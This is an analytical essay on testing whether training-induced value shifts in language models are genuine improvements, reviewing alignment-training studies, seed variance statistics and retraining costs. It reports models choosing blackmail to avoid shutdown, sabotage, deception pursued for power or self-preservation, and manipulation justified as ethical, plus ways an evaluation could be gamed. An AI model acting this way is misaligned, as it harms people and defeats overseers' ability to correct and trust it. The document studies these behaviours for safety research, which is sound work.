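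In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) try to explain any rule they want the model to follow. They worry about what a model might infer from a rule without a purpose. If it learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, it might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. They also think that values "merely imposed on us by others seem likely to be brittle", and they hope that Claude will come to agree with the values they describe. If they are right, values that a model adopts for good reasons should be steadier than values it picked up by accident. The claim that invariance is a sign of improvement depends on this difference.

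### Good conduct with and without the reasoning

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 made harmful choices in fictional scenarios designed to elicit them. In one, the model learns that the man about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, it made the harmful choice 22% of the time.

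The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. Although these conversations closely resembled the test, harmful choices fell only to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and oppose deception. They deleted this instruction before training. The AI still resisted in every example, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation. Training on the best version of these answers reduced harmful choices to about 3%.

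In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The AI discusses why the approval rule exists and declines to choose a new limit itself. This dataset contained 3 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) but worked as well as about 85 million tokens of tempting scenarios.

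| Training data | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None (original Claude Sonnet 4) | 22% |
| AI resists temptation, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| AI resists and reasons about ethics, about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| AI gives advice on dilemmas, 3 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

The last row comes from an experiment that left out one step in preparing the advice. Normally, Claude compared each draft answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. Without this step, most of the benefit disappeared.

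$R$, the share of a shift that remains after a change, puts these comparisons on one scale. Training on good conduct alone produced a 7-point fall, compared with 19 points when the examples included more ethical reasoning, so $R$ is about 0.37. For the final rewriting, $R$ is 3/21, or about 0.14. The researchers hoped for a low $R$ here, because a shift based on reasons should shrink when the reasons are missing. A low $R$ would be a bad sign if they had changed only the random seed.

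However, rewriting an answer can change its length and tone as well as its reasons, and a difference in length has already explained one striking result about the order of training data. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results for some of the tempting scenarios after cutting every dataset to 8,000 conversations, which controls for the number of examples but not for the length or writing quality of each answer.

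Another advantage of the advice data is that it resembles the test much less than the tempting scenarios do. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on tempting scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Its success on familiar scenarios was therefore a poor guide to its values elsewhere.

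### What the error bars measure

When the researchers instead left out the step that improved the users' questions, harmful choices rose from 1% to 2%. They say this difference is within their error bars, but in the text they don't explain what the bars measure or mention repeating the training with a new seed.

Error bars can reflect repeated sampling, in which researchers ask one trained model many questions, or repeated training, in which they train several models and compare them. If a model makes a harmful choice with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent questions, the standard error from sampling is

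$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model makes harmful choices on 3% of 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points. That error would be the same even if a second model, trained on the same data with a new seed, made harmful choices 10% of the time. The standard error reflects how precisely the researchers measured one model, so it can't show that a shift is invariant to the seed.

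Some indirect evidence suggests that the result wasn't an accident of one run. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, whereas Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time. The models with perfect scores differ in much more than their seeds. But their training changed in many ways besides teaching reasons, and Haiku 4.5 had practiced on scenarios similar to the test, so the scores don't isolate the effect of that teaching.

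### Whose values the model learned

Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that under another name, the model falls back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it from science fiction.

To change those expectations, they trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. But the models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

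An AI's name may indicate which character the model should portray, but a model with good values should presumably not sabotage cancer research under any name. The gap between "Claude" and "you" suggests that some of what the models learned was information about a character called Claude, which they hadn't fully adopted as their own outlook. A student can similarly write an accurate essay on Kant's ethics without becoming a Kantian. Neither result shows that the improvement is drift, since both concern the wording of the test rather than the training. But they limit what the developer can say about whether the values that improved are the model's own or those of the character it portrays.

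### Whether the change lasts

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether later training would erase the effect. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on documents about the constitution, and put all four through reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better aligned were still better aligned afterward.

This reinforcement learning used tasks that reward harmlessness, which makes it easier for the effects of the earlier training to persist. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that effects persisted less with a different model and different documents. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in similar settings, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or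 misaligned AIs.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) is a closer precedent for the fish-farm developer. It used synthetic documents to teach a Llama model compassion for animals, but the advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. Ordinary instructions about other subjects contain no argument against caring about animals, so the loss wasn't a response to a better argument. The original concern may still have been an improvement, just as a person can forget something true. But if good changes fade this easily, many of them will fail the test when a developer varies the later training.

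### One set of cheese preferences, two values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tests whether documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. A model spec is a document describing how a model should behave, and midtraining comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

The researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One attributed the tastes to a preference for affordable things, and the other to a preference for things associated with America. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on synthetic documents about the first spec and another copy on synthetic documents about the second. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese, which never revealed the reason for the tastes.

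The two models ended up with different values. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training with four seeds, and the error bars for this experiment show the variation between those runs.

They used the same method to reduce harmful choices in scenarios like Anthropic's, with a spec that explained why a model shouldn't do harm to preserve itself or its goals. Training on both documents and example conversations lowered the rate from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, again averaged over four seeds. Fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. Falls of 63 and 47 points are unlikely to be due to chance, though four runs give only a rough idea of how much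 the seed matters.

Their scaling curve is weaker evidence. Adding the documents gave better results at every size tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 fine-tuning examples, but the curve comes from one seed. Its error bands show differences between test scenarios, not between training runs.

Li and colleagues also provide a better-controlled comparison of reasons with rules. They wrote one spec with five bare rules, a second that explained the values behind those rules, and a third, as long as the second, that split the rules into more detailed ones. Both additions reduced harmful behavior, but the explanations did more to stop models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, such misuse fell from 20% to 2% with the explanations and to 12% with the detailed rules. Explanations therefore seem to help beyond adding length, although more detailed rules provided part of the benefit.

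### How firmly the documents fix a value

Another team tested these findings with less encouraging results. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, reproduced the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six models. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what a model learned from the cheese conversations, or whether documents praising America simply made it more pro-American. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value, the effect of combining the two kinds of training is

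$$T(\text{both}) - T(\text{cheese only}) - T(\text{documents only}) + T(\text{neither}).$$

A positive result means the combination did more than the two kinds of training would have done separately. Of the 12 pairings of model and value, six gave clearly positive results and one a marginal one. Llama showed the strongest effect for America (+0.16) but none for affordability (−0.04, within the margin of error). A Mistral model showed the reverse pattern. Baines and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so the random seed may explain some of the inconsistency. They found much stronger evidence that the documents had a direct effect. In three models, the documents about America produced more pro-America answers without the cheese conversations than with them.

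Their main experiment used a fictional shipping office, where an AI assigns crews to voyages. One set of documents described AI clerks who follow a charter that gives priority to qualified crews with the fewest recent jobs. Another set described clerks who maximize profit. Baines and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. In other versions of this data, they replaced 2% of the assignments with ones that only one of the motives would explain. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed the charter when the motives conflicted:

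| Earlier documents | All assignments ambiguous | 2% favor the charter | 2% favor profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 92% | 13% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 77% | 5% |
| Profit | 5% | 38% | 0% |

When all the assignments were ambiguous, the documents instilled either motive about equally well. The model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the one trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. But 164 assignments favoring profit overcame 190 million tokens of training for the charter.

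This reversal is reasonable for a system that predicts behavior. An assignment that fits both motives is no evidence for either. Suppose a charter-following clerk would mistakenly make a profit-seeking choice 5% of the time, and a profit-seeking clerk would always make it. Each of the 164 assignments would then favor the profit motive by 20 to 1, and a few would outweigh almost any earlier expectation. The 2% is therefore not an arbitrary training factor, because only those assignments show which motive the developer wants.

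As with the country music data, though, evidence of what a speaker would choose isn't a moral reason to choose it. The charter documents may not have given much of one either, since they presented applying the charter as the clerk's "defining objective" more than they argued it was fair.

The spec for the Qwen models did contain arguments, and those results held up better. Baines and colleagues reused the document-trained version of Qwen2.5 and rebuilt the later training. The resulting model made harmful choices 6% of the time, close to the original 5%. When they reversed 2% of the example answers to violate the spec, the rate rose to 31%. Without the documents, it was 65%. The documents gave protection, but a small amount of contrary data still undid a good part of the improvement.

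### One method in three model families

Changing the starting model can alter the result even more. In *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment*, Endo fine-tuned models on answers to 50 moral dilemmas. The answers appealed to universal principles such as justice and human dignity. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg considered such reasoning the highest of six stages of moral development. Reviewers scored the models' reasoning about new dilemmas by stage. They also counted deceptive answers to 40 prompts that asked the models to pursue power or self-preservation and permitted deception.

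| Model | Moral stage before and after | Deceptive answers before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Japanese) | 4.7 → 6.0 | 62.5% → 12.5% |
| GPT-4o (English) | 4.9 → 6.0 | 45% → 22.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.8 → 5.7 | 22.5% → 37.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.5 → 5.8 | 40% → 50% |

Two Llama 3 models also reasoned at a higher stage after the training, but they still gave deceptive answers 87.5% and 75% of the time. Endo calls the three outcomes success, resistance and a perverse effect. The Qwen models sometimes justified manipulation as serving a higher ethical purpose.

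This is weak evidence that the method backfires. In the larger Qwen model, deceptive answers rose from 9 to 15 out of 40, which is not statistically significant. Endo also fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service and the other models with LoRA, so the training method may explain the difference between model families. Notes in the paper's reference list describe two of the entries as only "plausible".

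The more believable result is that moral reasoning improved in every model family but conduct did not. A developer would conclude that the shift was invariant to the model family if she scored only reasoning, but not if she scored conduct. Baines and colleagues found a similar gap with better controls. One of their two charter-trained models followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%, yet they knew its rules about equally well and were about equally likely to endorse following rules over making a profit. The fish-farm developer should therefore give her model a task, such as ordering equipment for a farm, as well as asking what it thinks about fish.

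### Reasons and accidents

These experiments help distinguish dependence on an accident, which counts against a value shift at least as a warning, from dependence on reasons, which doesn't. Claude's improvement shrank when the examples contained less ethical reasoning, just as the woman at the station would have kept her old view of fish if the magazine had contained only recipes.

A shift based on good reasons should therefore survive changes to accidental features of training and weaken when the developer removes the reasons. Removing whole documents wouldn't test this well, because they also describe what the model is like. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, for instance, reports training Gemini 3 Flash on documents that present Gemini as already having certain traits, and then on conversations that demonstrate them. Teaching the model that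 "Gemini cares about animals" may be effective, but the statement isn't a reason to care about animals, just as "country fans want longer sentences" isn't a reason to write longer sentences. A better test would remove only the arguments and keep the descriptions, roughly as the comparison between bare rules and explained rules does.

A shift that behaves correctly in both respects may still not be an improvement, because the reasons behind it could be bad. The cheese models learned to value affordability or America depending on their documents. The researchers reported both results over four seeds, and that stability doesn't show which value is better. If a method installs good and bad values equally reliably, passing an invariance test gives the developer no more reason to think the value is good. Emergent misalignment, which can also recur under new seeds, raised the same difficulty, but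 its training data was plainly harmful. Here the training looks the same from the outside whichever value it teaches. Most people consider Claude's shift an improvement because they already think blackmail is wrong, and they would think so whether or not the shift survived a change of seed.

The shift can still have value even though opposite documents could have produced an opposite one. By Vavova's principle, the developer needs independent reason to think that the actual documents led to a mistake before discounting the shift. She can look for such a reason by reading the documents and judging their arguments, which she can't do with a random seed.

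She can also test whether the model distinguishes good arguments from bad ones. She could write two sets of documents of the same length and polish, one presenting the evidence that fish feel pain and arguing that their pain matters, and the other arguing that fish don't matter because they can't scream. If both sets move the model equally far in opposite directions, it is probably absorbing whatever conclusions it is trained on. If the sound arguments move it much further, and the difference persists under new seeds, that would be better evidence of improvement than the stability of either shift alone. She would need to repeat the experiment with weak arguments for fish and the strongest available arguments against, in case the model found it easier to learn concern for animals.

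## How the test could be run and what it would cost

Any version of the retraining test, including one that compares good arguments with bad ones, requires several trained models and a rule for how closely their scores must agree. The fish-farm developer should set that rule before she sees any results. Otherwise, with a few runs and several ways to score them, she could probably find a margin that lets a shift she likes pass.

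### A procedure

The following steps would work for a single value, such as concern for animals:

1. Choose the questions, the judge model and the rule that turns the judge's marks into a value score. Write down the margin, and whether it applies to the average shift or to every run.
2. List the factors that could vary, and say which are arbitrary and why. Rewordings belong on the list only if independent readers consider them equivalent. Answer length belongs on it too, since in *An Emergent Mirage* it largely determined whether misalignment returned.
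3. Retrain with the factors crossed, so that every setting of one factor occurs with every setting of the others. Four shuffles of the data and four sets of starting weights make 16 models.
4. Score each model more than once, with new answers and new judging each time.
5. Work out how much of the variation comes from each factor and how much from the scoring.
6. Compare each factor's effect with the margin, and report every run, including any that went wrong.

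If the developer changed the shuffle and the starting weights together, she couldn't tell which had moved the score. A factor can also stay fixed by accident. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, reports results for three seeds. In its code, the seed set the starting weights but wasn't passed to the shuffling step, so all three runs saw the data in the same order. The paper discloses this, but a reader who saw only "three seeds" would have assumed that both had varied. The developer should set each factor separately and check that it changed.

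### The same answers, scored again

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored answers that fine-tuned models had already given. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which judge model they used and whether an answer exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned. A developer who changed these settings between two runs could see a gap of about 9 percentage points between models that had given identical answers.

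EMERGE, the benchmark that Domingues and colleagues used to compare emergent misalignment in eight open models, is an attempt to standardize such choices. It has 3,202 items on eight kinds of harmful behavior, whereas the original research used eight open-ended questions. On those eight questions, models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero, but EMERGE showed that they had become more discriminatory. When the researchers ranked their 13 datasets by how much harm each caused, the two sets of questions ordered 21% of the dataset pairs differently.

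The scale matters as well. EMERGE divides each increase in a behavior by the room that was left for one:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}.$$

Gemma-4-31B gave deceptive answers to 70% of the relevant items before any fine-tuning, so its rate could rise by at most 30 percentage points. An average rise of 12 points therefore counted as a shift of about 0.4. On this scale, a margin of 0.05 would allow a change of only 1.5 points in that model's deception, but 5 points in a behavior it had never shown.

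The choice of judge and threshold affected comparisons between models much less. Domingues and colleagues tried 15 combinations of thresholds, and no model moved more than one place in the ranking. Their two judge models also put the eight models in the same order. The developer can therefore trust a comparison between runs scored the same way more than any single score.

Two judges can still make the same mistake. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, EMERGE's judges agreed with each other at 0.80 but with a human annotator at only about 0.60. The human labeled a sample chosen to be difficult, which probably explains part of the gap. She should have people check some of the answers, especially if one run's answers differ from the others in length or tone.

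### Separating the runs from the scoring

Two scores for the same model will differ slightly, because the model samples its answers at random and the judge may not mark them consistently. This noise makes the training look less stable than it is. If the errors are independent, the variances add up:

$$s^2_{\text{observed}} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{training}} + \sigma^2_{\text{scoring}}.$$

Suppose the shifts of 16 models have a variance of 25, or a standard deviation of 5 points. The developer then scores individual models repeatedly and finds a variance of 9 from measurement noise. Subtracting the noise leaves a variance of 16 due to training, which is a standard deviation of about 4 points between models. She can have the judge score the same answers twice to see how much of the noise comes from the judge.

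She can divide the remaining 16 by comparing averages. If models with the same shuffle tend to score alike whatever their starting weights, the shuffle matters. She might attribute 8 of the 16 to the shuffle, 4 to the starting weights, and 4 to particular combinations of the two and other factors, such as rounding on different hardware. She would then report that the shuffle accounts for half of the variation between runs, though with only four shuffles this would be a rough estimate.

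Asking more questions also reduces noise. In Zhang and colleagues' learning-schedule experiment, the largest gap between comparable runs shrank roughly according to a power law as the number of questions grew.

### When finding no difference means little

Suppose the developer trains four models with one wording of the training prompts and four with an equivalent wording. The average shifts differ by 1 point, which is not statistically significant on a standard test. She might conclude that the shift is invariant to the wording.

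That conclusion could be badly wrong, because eight runs may be too few to detect even a large effect of the wording. If runs with the same wording have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 90% interval for the difference between the wordings goes from about −20 to +22 points. A developer who relied on significance tests would also have an incentive to train fewer models, since a smaller experiment is less likely to find a difference.

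An equivalence test removes that incentive. It starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as the margin $m$, and the developer has to rule this out. If $d$ is the observed difference and $SE$ its standard error, she needs

$$-m < d - t \cdot SE \quad \text{and} \quad d + t \cdot SE < m,$$

where $t$ depends on the number of runs. In other words, the whole 90% interval has to lie within the margin. (The interval is 90% because she makes two one-sided tests at 5% each.)

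With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 15, the same eight runs would give an interval from −1.7 to +3.7, which passes at a margin of 5. At 15, she would need about 50 runs for each wording to pass, even if the observed difference were zero. Until then, she should report her result as inconclusive.

Random seeds need a slightly different test, because the overall variation between runs matters rather than the difference between any two seeds. The researcher should calculate an upper bound on the standard deviation across runs and compare it with the largest value she would tolerate.

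### Twelve points under two standard deviations

Suppose two changes to the training data each raise the score for concern about animals by 12 points on average over 8 runs. The standard deviation across runs is 2 points under change A and 15 points under change B.

The developer can calculate two different intervals. One covers the average shift and the other covers the shift in a single further run:

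$$\bar{D} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar{D} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}.$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the observed average, $s$ is the standard deviation, $n$ is 8 and $t$ is about 2.36. The results assume that the shifts follow a bell curve:

| | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 12 | 12 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 2 | 15 |
| 95% interval for the average shift | 10.3 to 13.7 | −0.5 to 24.5 |
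| 95% interval for one further run | 7 to 17 | −26 to 50 |
| 95% upper bound on the standard deviation | 3.6 | 27 |

Change A almost certainly raises the score, and the next model she trains with it should be within about 5 points of the average. Change B may have no effect on average. A hundred runs would settle whether it does, but the interval for one further run would still be about −18 to 42.

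If she had reported only "an average gain of 12 points", the two changes would have looked identical.

### What a few runs can rule out

She may care only that the shift always goes in the same direction. Suppose that it does in all $n$ runs. If the true chance of a reversal is $q$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-q)^n$. The largest $q$ that would still give her such a result 5% of the time is

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

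| Runs without a reversal | 95% upper bound on the chance of a reversal |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

*Model Spec Midtraining* uses four seeds for its main results. Even if all four shift in the same direction, that agreement alone can't rule out that half of all runs would shift the other way. This bound ignores the size of the shifts, so it is too pessimistic when they are large and similar in size. Four falls of about 60 points are much stronger evidence than four falls of 1 point.

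The extra confidence, however, assumes that results follow a bell curve, and an occasional run may go badly wrong even when the others look normal. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* mentions repeated pretraining of Pythia-style models that was broadly stable but included identifiable outliers. Eight ordinary runs don't show how often such outliers occur.

Counting the runs that improve can also miss an unstable change. If change B's true average effect is 12 points with a standard deviation of 15, about 21% of its runs would lower the score, but a set of eight runs would still all raise it about 15% of the time.

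### What the runs would cost

The cost depends mostly on how far back in training the developer has to go. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give an unusually full account for an open model with 32 billion parameters. Training took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 graphics processors (GPUs), which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining and two shorter stages after it took 47 of those days, and post-training took 9. One run of supervised fine-tuning used 256 GPUs for 36 hours. At the same price, repeating each part would cost roughly the following:

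| What the developer repeats | Once | Eight times |
|---|---|---|
| All training | $2.75 million | $22 million |
| All post-training | $440,000 | $3.5 million |
| One supervised fine-tuning run | $18,000 | $150,000 |

The figure in the middle row is probably too high for a repeat, because the nine days included trying several settings and recovering from crashes. Pretraining costs more at larger scale. Ettinger and colleagues cite $5.6 million for DeepSeek V3, counting only GPU-hours.

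Other developers divide compute between training stages differently. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 235,000 GPU-hours for pretraining and 4,000 for post-training, a ratio of almost 60 to 1. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 17,200 GPU-hours for supervised fine-tuning, roughly half the 35,000 used for further pretraining, and only 763 for the final reinforcement learning run. Repeating only the fine-tuning can therefore still take substantial compute.

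The fish-farm developer at first needs only a last stage of fine-tuning on a small data set, which takes far less compute. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on 9,000 examples took about 1.5 hours on four GPUs. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) reports about half a GPU-hour for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, summed over three small data sets. Generating and rewriting the training examples raised the total to 3 to 14 GPU-hours, but the developer could reuse her examples unless the examples were what she was varying.

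At the same hourly price, 59 runs of half a GPU-hour each would cost about $60, so the cost of training doesn't justify using a single seed in small experiments. Running Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning 59 times would cost more than $1 million.

Scoring adds time and expense. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning took 36 hours, and evaluating, merging and checking the results took about 12 more. Domingues and colleagues used only ten answers per open-ended prompt because of the cost, and they chose the cheaper of two similar judges so that it could score everything.

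### Cheaper substitutes

With small models, even pretraining is affordable to repeat. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes pretraining a 2-billion-parameter model for less than $5,090. *LinMix* (2026) reports 233 GPU-hours for a 1-billion-parameter model and about 1,700 for a 4-billion-parameter one. Sixteen crossed runs of the 1-billion-parameter model would take about 3,700 GPU-hours, less than the post-training of EngGPT2 alone.

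It is unclear how well such results carry over to large models. In EMERGE, susceptibility to emergent misalignment had no clear relationship to model size. Two Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters scored almost the same (0.217 and 0.220), while the newer Gemma 4 with 31 billion scored 0.079. Small models may also fail to understand what the developer wants to teach. Ettinger and colleagues note that models trained with little computing power can perform at chance on math and multiple-choice questions. Such a model could hardly change its values because of an argument about pain receptors in fish. Small models are more useful for choosing which factors to vary in a few expensive runs of large models.

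Repeating only the last stage of training can't rule out a quirk of the pretrained model as the cause, because every run starts from that model. The developer can reduce this risk by also fine-tuning two or three open models from other families on the same examples. If only her model comes to care about fish, her examples probably aren't the whole explanation.

The substitute that takes the least compute would be to predict the value shift from the data without training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tested this, mainly on a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. The researchers recorded which of two values the model's answers favored on about 44,000 queries, then used these comparisons to rank 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. Values related to safety rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during preference training. Reinforcement learning changed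 the ranking much less.

To predict these changes, they represented each value as a direction $v$ in the model's activations. For each of the $N$ training examples, they also calculated a direction $u_i$ in which the example should push the model, for instance by subtracting the activations for the model's own answer from those for the answer in the data. The prediction for a value is the average overlap:

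$$\text{predicted change} \propto \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i \cdot v.$$

Predicted changes mostly correlated positively with actual changes, and using 1% of the examples gave similar predictions. The researchers still call their results "somewhat inconclusive". Many values rose and fell with the model's general tendency to refuse requests, so a method that detected only refusals could appear to predict dozens of values. The researchers wrote new queries that avoid refusals, but the values remained linked. The method also failed on a data set meant to make models harmless. The preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones but less safe than the answers the model already gave, so training on them made the model less safe.

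Even an accurate method of this kind couldn't replace retraining. It ranks changes without estimating their size, so it can't show whether a shift stays within 5 points. More fundamentally, it gives the same prediction for every seed, so at best it estimates $\bar{D}$, the average shift, and not $\delta(f)$, the part that varies between runs. The developer could still use it to screen rewordings of her data, and retrain with any that change the prediction a lot.

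Reading the examples isn't a safe alternative either. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 answers about settings where it is normal to select by sex, such as animal breeding. A judge model had already removed the few answers it considered misaligned. On questions about gender equality among people, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%, while scores on general alignment tests barely changed. Bakman and colleagues conclude that developers need to evaluate models thoroughly after training. A fish-farm data set with advice on which sex to stock could have a similar effect, and questions about animals alone would not detect it.

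### What researchers and developers do about seeds

The number of training runs varies a good deal between studies. Domingues and colleagues trained each of their 104 combinations of model and data set with one seed, because using more seeds would have required much more computing. They state that their error bars don't include variation between runs. Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to justify the number of runs by the size of the effect they claim, which seems better than requiring a fixed number.

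*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), a study of grammar, is a good example of how to report results. It lists the result for each of five seeds next to the mean and standard deviation, so readers can see that every predicted effect had the same sign across all five. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of the same fine-tuning on a 35-billion-parameter model differed by more than the effect of any change the researchers made to the data or method. Yet all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended. Because one property of a model can be stable across runs while another varies, the developer has to test each value separately.

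Some developers already train several versions of a model with different data orders, though they do it to improve performance. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the makers of OLMo 2 tried several orders late in its training. They kept one version of the 1-billion-parameter model and averaged the weights of several versions of the larger ones. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the average of three versions did at least as well as the best single one on all six data mixtures tested. Olmo 3's developers also averaged the weights of two parallel runs.

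These developers have already paid for part of an invariance test. If they measured the values of each version before merging, they would learn how much the data order matters, and the added cost would be little more than that of scoring.

### Stability without better values

A developer who wants to pass the test could train for low variance directly, most easily by changing the model less. If she shrinks the corrections during training until every shift under change B is a tenth as large, the average falls from 12 points to 1.2 and the standard deviation from 15 to 1.5. Nearly every run now lies within 5 points of the average, but a fifth still lower the score. To keep a model from passing just because its shifts are smaller, she should also report the standard deviation divided by the average shift, which is 1.25 in both cases.

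It would be harder to catch her if she penalized differences between runs, or tried many training methods and kept the most consistent one. The objection is right that either method would make a pass nearly worthless, because shifts that aren't improvements would pass almost as often as improvements.

She can check for this by applying the same method to bad data, such as the documents that dismiss fish because they can't scream. If the resulting shift is just as stable, the method stabilizes whatever values it is used to train. This check roughly doubles the cost, and it works best if someone else chooses the bad data and some of the factors after she has settled on the method.

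Averaging the weights of many runs produces invariance by construction. If a model's value score depended linearly on its weights, averaging $k$ independent runs would divide the score's standard deviation by $\sqrt{k}$. Averaging 25 runs under change B would leave the shift at about 12 points but reduce the standard deviation from 15 to 3. Repeating the procedure with 25 new runs would give nearly the same result.

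Averaging seems to produce a compromise even though real models aren't linear. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), two small classification models trained with different seeds disagreed on 9.5% of decisions, while their average disagreed with each of them on only 5.2%. The averaged models were not measurably more accurate than the models that went into them.

Averaging removes much of the drift, which is the part of a shift that varies with the seed, so users are less likely to get a model whose values depend on an unlucky shuffle. But it doesn't change the remaining part, $\bar{D}$, whether that part is good or bad. If a training set reduced concern for animals by 12 points on average, averaging would make that reduction just as stable as an improvement.

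Choosing which runs to average can also bias the test. *Trajectory Soup* (2026), which describes merging models from separate training runs, warns that it used the same validation scores to choose the models and to report the results, so the reported results are not fully independent of the choice. If a developer merged only the runs that showed the most concern for fish, then reported their agreement on the same questions, that agreement would reflect her selection. She should test all the separate models before merging any of them, and report how much they varied even if users will only see the merged model.
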